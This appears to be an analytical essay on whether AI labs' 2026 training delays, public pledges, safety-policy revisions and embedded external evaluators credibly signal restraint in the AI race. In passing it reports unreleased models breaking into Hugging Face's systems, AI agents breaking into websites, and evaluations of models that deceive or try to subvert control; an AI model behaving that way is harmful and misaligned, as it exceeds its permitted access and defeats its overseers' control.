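- **Politics and criticism.** Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that power was about to shift in Washington and that calls for restrictions on AI were growing. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it listed its shares.

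There is no direct evidence that any of these drove the decision, and Amodei's own reasons could be true alongside all of them. Another commenter thought faking a pause would be reckless after such a public statement, because an employee would probably expose it. That risk makes an outright lie unlikely, but it does less to rule out the possibility that Anthropic really did delay the run but would have lost most of the six weeks anyway. Embedded evaluators could help check this if they could see the original schedule.

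Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) only partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

### Why did the shares go up?

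Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) puts the increase in the company's market value at $190 billion. If the delay caused this, shareholders profited from it, and a racer that cared about its share price would have been willing to make the same announcement.

But the shares were already recovering before Amodei published anything. They had gained about 11 per cent on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The previous week's low was $73.85, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). That was below the $83 at which Anthropic had first sold the shares, so some buyers may have been looking for a bargain. Other technology shares also rose that Monday. Alphabet, which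 owns Google DeepMind, gained 7.4 per cent, and several cybersecurity companies gained 8 to 12 per cent after Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in a newer kind of encryption.

We cannot infer what the delay cost from the share price, because so much else was going on. The $1.9 billion in the illustration above is only 1 per cent of that day's gain. Investors may also have liked other parts of the essay, or concluded that a company willing to wait must be comfortably ahead. And a share price reflects expected profits, while a lab that is racing may want to reach some level of AI first for reasons that have little to do with shareholders.

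The rise in the share price is evidence against the delay being a large financial sacrifice. It might also make reversing the decision more awkward if some investors bought shares because they approved of the caution.

### Is 14 days too short to matter?

Anthropic's promise on 30 November to wait 14 days required no immediate sacrifice. The company faces a new delay each time it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Anthropic decides which models qualify, and it called the scheme an experiment, so it could stop waiting without obviously breaking its word.

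The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the offer almost worthless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control of the world. Even if all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, the total gain would be 84 days. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to about 50 km/h, but he now thinks 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure.

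His assumption that progress would stop is generous to Anthropic, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do 14 days' worth of work instead of 21, measured at the old speed. Once they have the new model, they can make up the missing seven days' worth in 4.7 days. In general, waiting W days for a model that speeds up research by a factor of s sets the lab back by W × (1 − 1/s) days.

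| Speed-up from the new model | Setback from a 14-day wait | From a 60-day wait | From a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

With a doubling at every generation, Häggström's 84 days would shrink to 42. The setback would be even smaller if Anthropic would have spent part of each fortnight testing the model before relying on it.

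Such a short wait is also a weak signal, since a racer could wait that long without losing much, as with an opening move at very low stakes in Kydd's theory. The wait is at least well targeted, because it restricts research on more capable models, which matters most to a racer, and leaves Anthropic free to sell the model or use it for safety research.

Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. A lab that followed this principle would not be a reciprocator, because it would hold back even against a racer. A reciprocator that feared exploitation might propose 60 to 90 days for everyone while accepting 14 days on its own, but a racer that wanted to look like a reciprocator could make the same offer.

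A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended the conditional approach with a hypothetical. Suppose AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and 60 per cent if somebody else does. Anthropic would then make a bad outcome more likely by stopping alone. The argument depends heavily on Anthropic's confidence that it is safer than its rivals, and every lab has reason to believe that about itself.

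### Does a delay help China?

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, raised the opposite objection after Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September 2026. He argued that slowing down lets less scrupulous adversaries catch up. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise he would conclude they wanted regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He was in effect asking for a costly signal while arguing that the United States would bear the cost.

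Amodei accepted part of the objection, writing in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as America leads China, because a longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead. In the November essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. Mowshowitz summarises the rest of Amodei's reply as saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter controls on chips, and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

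Whether a six-week delay is a reasonable precaution depends on the size of that lead. It would use up about 12 per cent of a 12-month lead, which is Amodei's upper figure, but 45 per cent of the 93-day lead in Raschka's comparison of released models.

A slower American lab may also slow its Chinese competitors. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that Chinese companies would have worse models and algorithms to steal, and less capable models to distil, which means training their own models on another model's answers. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make theft harder, the delay could protect some of its lead. Anthropic would then give up less by delaying, so the delay would be a weaker signal of cooperation.

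Chinese labs have little reason to find the delay reassuring. CSET calls sending several signals at once multivalent signalling, and warns that the signals can contradict each other. Amodei announced the delay in the same essay where he insisted that authoritarian states must not get to powerful AI first. OpenAI could read the delay as an invitation to slow down together, but a Chinese lab would more likely see a leading lab that plans to slow down only as far as its lead allows.

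### Restricting a model that the lab can still use

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its most capable model so far and judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a broad release. It gave selected technology partners access through a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could prepare before less careful developers had similar models.

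Anthropic paid an instalment cost, in sales lost for as long as it kept most customers out. Outsiders can't easily estimate how large that cost was. A very capable model can be expensive to run, so a lab short of chips might have preferred a small group of customers. Restricting access also made it less likely that criminals would use the model and their victims would sue, and it made the model harder for competitors to distil. The stated reason fits the published evidence about hacking well, but a lab that was racing would have had most of the same reasons to restrict access.

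A lab can keep a model from the public and still use it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, describes a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that the company intended only for internal use. A lab can give up sales in this way while its own researchers work with the best model available. That would do little to reassure a rival that fears falling behind in research, and the rival might worry more because it could no longer see how far ahead the lab was.

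Restrictions on internal use are more relevant to a race. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. This delay slows the lab's own work, as the 14-day wait would, but is even harder for outsiders to observe than an unreleased product.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

In an interview on 11 September 2026, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public that year. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes him as saying that the timing would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety". He added that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interests. On this view, staying private makes it easier for OpenAI to slow a model later, though it does not itself slow one.

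Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, shows that people had expected a 2027 listing for months and had heard at least three explanations for the date. When OpenAI's finance chief told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner, the explanation was readiness. In June the reported reason was money, since Altman was said to be holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. The safety explanation came last, but Stan notes that this does not make it untrue.

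Market conditions alone could explain the decision. Shares in Elon Musk's SpaceX had jumped after its own listing and then fallen quickly, and the war with Iran had unsettled markets. Legal exposure could also explain it. Swarms of AI agents had recently broken into websites, and a company selling shares has to describe such risks to investors, who may sue if it leaves something out.

Waiting to list can be costly. Anthropic's listing in November raised $81 billion. If private money cost OpenAI one percentage point a year more than public money, raising the same sum privately would cost it about $800 million extra over a year. But if OpenAI later sold its shares at a higher price, it would have gained by waiting. A racer that expected a better price in 2027 would also have waited, and it would have kept its privacy in the meantime.

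Altman argues that a private company has more freedom to be cautious. This is plausible, since public shareholders can sell at the first sign of lower growth, but they don't always do so. Anthropic's shares closed at their highest price yet on the day it announced its training delay, 11 days after its listing.

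## What do public pledges and written safety policies reveal?

Unlike delaying a model, signing a pledge does not set a lab back immediately, so the signature is cheap talk unless breaking the pledge would harm the lab. In the earlier example, a racer gained 5 by exploiting a rival that held back, so a pledge would restrain the racer only if it expected to lose more than 5 by reneging. Nobody can put such a number on a real pledge, but its strength depends on how clearly the lab has said what it will do and on whether anyone who matters to the lab would punish it for doing something else.

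### Three early pledges

OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival, and to help it, would require a very large sacrifice to keep, but a breach would be hard for outsiders to prove. OpenAI said it would settle the details case by case, and gave as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI judges whether a rival has such a chance and whether the rival's values are good enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic as winning the AI race, and OpenAI was still competing with it. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic was not close enough, or was not the kind of project it had in mind, which would leave outsiders unable to identify a breach and punish it.

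In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies signed over the following year. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased model weights from theft and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. None of the eight required a company to slow down, so a company that intended to race could keep them all.

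The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, came much closer to a promise of restraint. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This promise did not depend on what rivals did. But each company sets its own thresholds, and can set them so high that it never has to stop.

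### How well have companies kept their pledges?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 signatories' publicly disclosed conduct against a detailed rubric based on the eight White House commitments. The average score was about 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

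This method counts a commitment as unmet if the company discloses nothing about it. A company may have good security and good reasons not to describe it to thieves, so a zero does not prove that it broke its commitment, only that a rival could not tell whether it had kept it. OpenAI's high score is also limited evidence of its intentions, because the commitments required little that a company intent on racing would mind doing.

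The Seoul commitments led companies to write safety frameworks. Anthropic had published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Almost none of the frameworks specified the capabilities at which the company would pause development, which is what a rival most needs to know.

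Some companies failed to keep even the simpler promises. xAI had only a draft framework by the February 2025 deadline, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and published it in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took more than a month to publish detailed safety information. Google's penalty was an open letter that August, in which 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments.

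### The right to rewrite a promise

A lab may be able to escape a promise by changing it rather than breaking it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, is voluntary, and the company's board can change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

Suppose a racer would lose 12 on average by breaching its pledge outright, as in the earlier example, but only 3, through complaints, by rewriting it. The racer gets 7 if it complies and 12 − 3 = 9 if it rewrites the pledge and then exploits its rival. A pledge therefore deters exploitation only if every way out of it, including rewriting it, would leave the racer worse off than complying.

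If Lab B learns that Lab A has changed its pledge before A can benefit, B will race too, and A ends up with 2 − 3 = −1. A would do better to leave the pledge unchanged. Publishing the change on the day it takes effect may give B enough warning if A still has to complete a training run that takes months, but is much less likely to if A has already built the model.

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years. These changes matter most to a rival:

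| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | First version; Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" |
| October 2024 | Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promised to define the tests for its next safety level before it built models at the current one |
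| May 2025 | The security standard for more dangerous models no longer covered sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable |
| April to July 2026 | Four smaller revisions, two of which altered the threshold for automated AI research |

The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that security standard. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model and that the threats in question did not depend much on theft. That may be right, but a lab that expected to miss its own standard would have made the same change. Other revisions tightened the policy, such as one in April 2026 that gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

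### Clauses about competitors

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy split its precautions into those the company will take whatever its rivals do and those it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped development while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

A reciprocator is willing to hold back only if its rivals do, so it would want a clause like this, and the clause is not a sign of bad faith. But Williams and Freund point out that the new policy also reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do so first, or if it has a clear lead. In Kydd's theory, a lab builds trust by holding back first and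 seeing how rivals respond, which is closer to the old policy.

An appendix to Anthropic's safety policy sets out when it will delay a very capable model. If Anthropic is well ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it is not well ahead, it promises to match its competitors' safety, by delaying if necessary, once it has strong evidence that all competitors with similar models can make such a case. If there are four such competitors, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all four do so is 41 per cent. Two labs with identical clauses could also keep racing indefinitely without breaking their policies, because each would be waiting for evidence about the other.

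Anthropic says it may pause in other circumstances, and its training delay in November shows that it does not always wait for its rivals. But a rival could not have relied on that delay, because the policy did not require it.

The lab also decides when a threshold has been crossed. Williams and Freund describe a perverse incentive in the old policy. Declaring that a model had become dangerous would have triggered very expensive safeguards, or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. The threshold for automated AI research leaves a lot of room for judgement. Under the July 2026 version, one way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic would not count a case in which AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down by as much. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled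 does not settle whether the threshold was crossed, because it covered only well-specified tasks and used a different baseline.

### What did dropping the pause promise cost Anthropic?

Semafor reported that an Anthropic board member defended the February change as a move to more flexible responses instead of "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, and it describes the kind of tied-hands commitment that the company had decided against.

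Anthropic's reputation suffered. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund agree that trust declined. The old policy had always contained an escape clause, but many readers had thought the promise to pause was binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them.

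It is harder to find a penalty large enough to have deterred a lab that wanted to race. After Anthropic broke its promise, its sales kept growing quickly, and nine months later investors paid $81 billion for its shares. Both figures might have been higher if it had kept the promise, but nothing suggests a large loss.

This may understate the penalty for an outright breach. Anthropic announced the change before any model had forced it to pause, gave its reasons and kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first, but came to think it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not honor. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. A rival that shared those doubts lost little protection in February, because it had never counted on the promise.

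The change did remove a possible signal. A company that stopped work because its own rules required it would have shown that it took the danger seriously. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, in which it could call the risk unacceptably high and still defend going ahead. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would provoke the same reaction as a halt.

### OpenAI's framework under pressure

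In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For "Critical" capabilities, it requires safeguards during development as well. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it settled little about the level of assurance. OpenAI had also not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

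The April 2025 version added a clause about competitors, which drew criticism, as Fortune (2025) reported. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Rivals would at least learn from the public acknowledgement that the rules had changed, but OpenAI itself judges whether the other conditions are met.

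The framework faced a harder test in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed two problems. Unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and a forthcoming model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards.

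To OpenAI's credit, it applied its own rule here in a way that created work for it. But the announcement also advertised how capable Astra was, so it was not purely a sacrifice. A company that rewrites a rule just as it begins to bind may be acting on what it has learned or on what it would like to avoid. Outsiders could not agree on who was enforcing the rule. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI maintained that the team still existed.

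Plaintiffs sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which would have exposed the company to legal claims even if it had never published a framework.

### Do audiences punish broken promises?

Fearon assumed that domestic audiences punish leaders who make public threats and then back down. Michael Tomz tested this in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), using survey experiments on American adults. Everyone read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the US president said that the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The outcome was the same in both, but about 16 percentage points more people disapproved of the president who had made the empty threat. Disapproval grew if the president had escalated further before backing down. Many respondents said they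 were worried about the country's reputation.

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) doubted that this happens outside surveys. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, they looked for audience costs in real crises after 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually avoided threats clear enough to commit them to acting. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched the leader's earlier statements, and they worried about national honour whether or not anyone had made a threat. Audience costs were a secondary influence in a few cases, where the public already wanted a tough policy.

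The two findings are compatible. People may dislike broken promises when a researcher shows them one in isolation, yet pay little attention when many other things are happening at once. Leaders may also avoid backing down from clear threats because they expect punishment, in which case historians would see few penalties even though leaders feared them.

Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) found in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* that a president lost less approval for backing down if he cited new information as the reason. A lab can almost always cite new information, because the technology changes every few months. All of these studies concern threats, and Yoder's review found that the penalty for breaking an assurance tends to be smaller or absent.

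### Who is a lab's audience?

A president's audience can vote. A lab's audience is more scattered, and some of it wants the lab to go faster.

Employees probably have the most power over a lab, because they are scarce and can see much of what happens. Anthropic's policy helps them act as an audience. The company shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, accepts anonymous reports of breaches and says it will not use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. But employees who notice a problem cannot always get it fixed. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face incident.

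Safety advocates outside the companies have some influence, at least over Anthropic. In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft AI bill that Anthropic had written. Advocates were "viscerally angry" and said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company agreed to revise it (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than nothing. Redrafting a bill is a much smaller concession than pausing, so the episode does not show that advocates could make the company pause.

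Customers mostly buy a model for what it can do, and there is little sign that they follow revisions to safety policies. The US government could hurt any of these companies, but President Trump has said that he will never "stifle" the technology. A lab that kept a pledge to slow down might therefore displease the government, the most powerful member of its audience.

### 12 September 2026

On that Saturday, the heads of four leading labs publicly agreed within nine hours that AI development should slow down. According to Berkowitz's timeline, Amodei published his 3,800-word essay on pacing the frontier at 10 a.m. Washington time. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, quoted it an hour later and wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, followed at 7 p.m.

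| Speaker | What he said about pace | What he promised to do |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Labs must improve their models more slowly | Admit embedded evaluators to Anthropic |
| Musk | Amodei is right | Nothing specific |
| Altman | The frontier needs pacing | Admit evaluators to OpenAI as well |
| Hassabis | The direction is correct, but the details need work | Nothing specific |

The statements about pace were close to cheap talk, because none of the four men said how much his company would slow down, or when, so nobody could catch him breaking his word. Amodei said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training. Of the three steps in his plan, Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, while limits on the speed of progress would need agreement among companies and help from governments. The commitment on evaluators was less like cheap talk, because outsiders could see whether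 they arrived.

A lab that intended to keep racing had several reasons to join in the public statements about safety. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, with midterm elections 51 days away. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argue in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that money could be the real motive, since Anthropic and OpenAI were spending so much on investment. A company spending that much would be glad if everyone could spend less. These motives are compatible with sincere concern, but they explain why a lab with no such concern would have made the same statement.

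A public statement may do little to bind the person who signs it. Elon Musk, for example, incorporated xAI in March 2023 and later that month signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says but that his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf expects Amodei's proposals to change whenever they get in the company's way. The February rewrite of the safety policy partly supports that prediction, but the training delay announced 11 weeks after the essay counts against it.

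### David Sacks's challenge

Sacks dared the labs to slow down without waiting for the government, telling them they could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He objected to what the companies wanted in return: an exemption from antitrust law, which he said would let them form a cartel, and a government approval process that would replace ordinary liability for unsafe products.

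Two days later he told Bloomberg that making a safe product was a basic duty, and that the labs seemed to be bargaining over it. 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese-language report of the interview, adds that he would accept standards for transparency and audits if the auditors were truly independent.

Sacks was right that talk alone proved little, and that no law prevented a single lab from slowing down. Antitrust law can hinder agreements between competitors, but it doesn't stop one company from being cautious. He also said that if the labs didn't slow down, "we'll know" that they had wanted regulation for their own benefit, but that doesn't follow. In the stag hunt, a reciprocator holds back only if it thinks its rival probably will too, so a lab that declined to go first might be a racer or a reciprocator that feared its rival would race. A lab's decision not to slow down would therefore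 reveal very little about it, though a decision to slow down could be informative.

### Did the endorsements make reversal more expensive?

Since 12 September, labs that want to race have been less able to claim that none of their serious competitors is willing to slow down. Altman gave up two other excuses when he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On 29 September he told a television interviewer that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". Employees, legislators and journalists can quote these statements if OpenAI speeds up. Sacks, who opposed an industry-wide slowdown, had already promised to draw attention to any failure.

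OpenAI also kept the most specific promise Altman made that weekend, announcing its first embedded assessments on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. We can't tell whether it would have done so without the public promise, but breaking a promise this easy to check would have been embarrassing.

The vaguer statements probably made it only slightly more damaging for the labs to reverse course. If all four labs speed up again, each can blame the others and claim that it would otherwise have gone even faster. Snyder and Borghard's findings suggest that the public would then care more about whether AI was causing harm than about what anyone had said in September. Amodei and Altman have more to lose than Musk or Hassabis because they said more, and more often.

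### The industry's promise to police itself

Seventeen days after the essay, Trump and six technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the executives as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, each company would set up internal controls on its models, empower a team to check that the controls worked, work with an independent external auditor, and create a board committee to evaluate the results.

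None of the four steps limits how fast a company develops AI, although the leaders of four signatory labs had endorsed slower progress earlier in the month. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, but Duball found no announced means of enforcement. A lab had so little to lose by signing that both a reciprocator and a racer would have signed.

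A racer might have most reason to dislike the external audit, since an auditor could discover that it was breaking its promises. But under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so the audit will not help rivals judge whether the company is keeping its promises unless the company publishes the reports.

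## What would bind a lab that later wants to break its word?

A tie holds a lab to its word if the lab would lose more than it would gain by breaking its word. That depends on how likely somebody is to notice a breach, how large the penalty would be, and how easily the lab could remove the tie first.

In the earlier pledge example, a racer that stood to gain 5 by cheating complied if its audiences punished half of all breaches, but cheated if they punished only one in ten, because its expected penalty was then only 2.4. Suppose that admitting outside assessors raises the chance of punishment from one in ten to one in two. If the racer would lose 2 by sending the assessors away, it can dismiss them and then cheat, for a total expected loss of 4.4, which is still less than its gain of 5. The assessors restrain it only if it would lose more than 2.6 by dismissing them, or if the rival treats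 their dismissal as a warning and starts racing at once.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Under Amodei's September commitment, embedded evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trained its models and the finished models. He called this the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and asked governments to require it of other leading developers.

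Access during development matters because a lab can break a promise to slow down long before it releases anything. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, makes a similar point about safety in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that checks on a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier.

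On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. Six METR employees received company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the internal design of its models. It says it withholds the last because of the risk of leaks, since evaluators also work with other companies.

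METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still demand redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into them. But METR may tell readers what access it had. Without that right, readers could not distinguish a clean result from a censored one.

### What the evaluators have been able to report

METR had already shown that it would criticise Anthropic under less favourable terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the power to veto the whole review, but it removed nothing. According to 春夏冬, the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards.

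The next assessment was harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader power than the one in its October announcement. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

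Even so, METR told outsiders something they could not have learned from Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference was not trivial, also because doubling is close to the wording of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

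Better terms may not solve the problem that redactions pose for a rival, because the details that would best show whether a lab is racing are often the ones that would help a competitor race. An evaluator can publish a conclusion and keep the evidence secret, but then the rival has to trust the evaluator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it should not. Ties as close as METR's to AI companies might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

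Funding raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, although it would prefer a pooled fund or government money. Accenture is too large to depend on one AI company, but it may still want to keep a valuable client. Anthropic and METR, a non-profit, have discussed a trial in which METR would use its own funds.

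### Who can end the arrangement?

Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He wrote this a month before the terms came out, but it remains largely true. Anthropic let the evaluators in voluntarily, and no law requires it to keep them. Bank examiners, whom Anthropic cites as a precedent, work for a regulator that the bank cannot dismiss.

Evaluators do make it harder for a lab to change its plans quietly. If Anthropic expelled METR, journalists and rivals would notice within days and would probably assume the worst. The evaluators therefore work partly as an alarm, which is useful to a rival that can still respond but less useful if Anthropic already has a lead that nobody can close.

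EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic aims to propose, by 15 December, ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI backs, would be a more direct remedy. It would make embedded evaluators compulsory, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). If the bill passed, a lab could dismiss its evaluators only by breaking the law or getting it changed.

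### OpenAI's narrower version

Two months after Altman promised to match Anthropic, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the projects.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
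| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk team, with exclusions | Limited to an agreed scope | OpenAI's internal tests of alignment |
| Main subject | Risk levels, incidents and safeguards | Whether models try to subvert attempts to control them | Whether those tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Public reporting | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Public reports, and a right to explain the limits of the work | Findings for the public as well as the company |

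NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot did not meet the pledge. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's project, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a conclusion.

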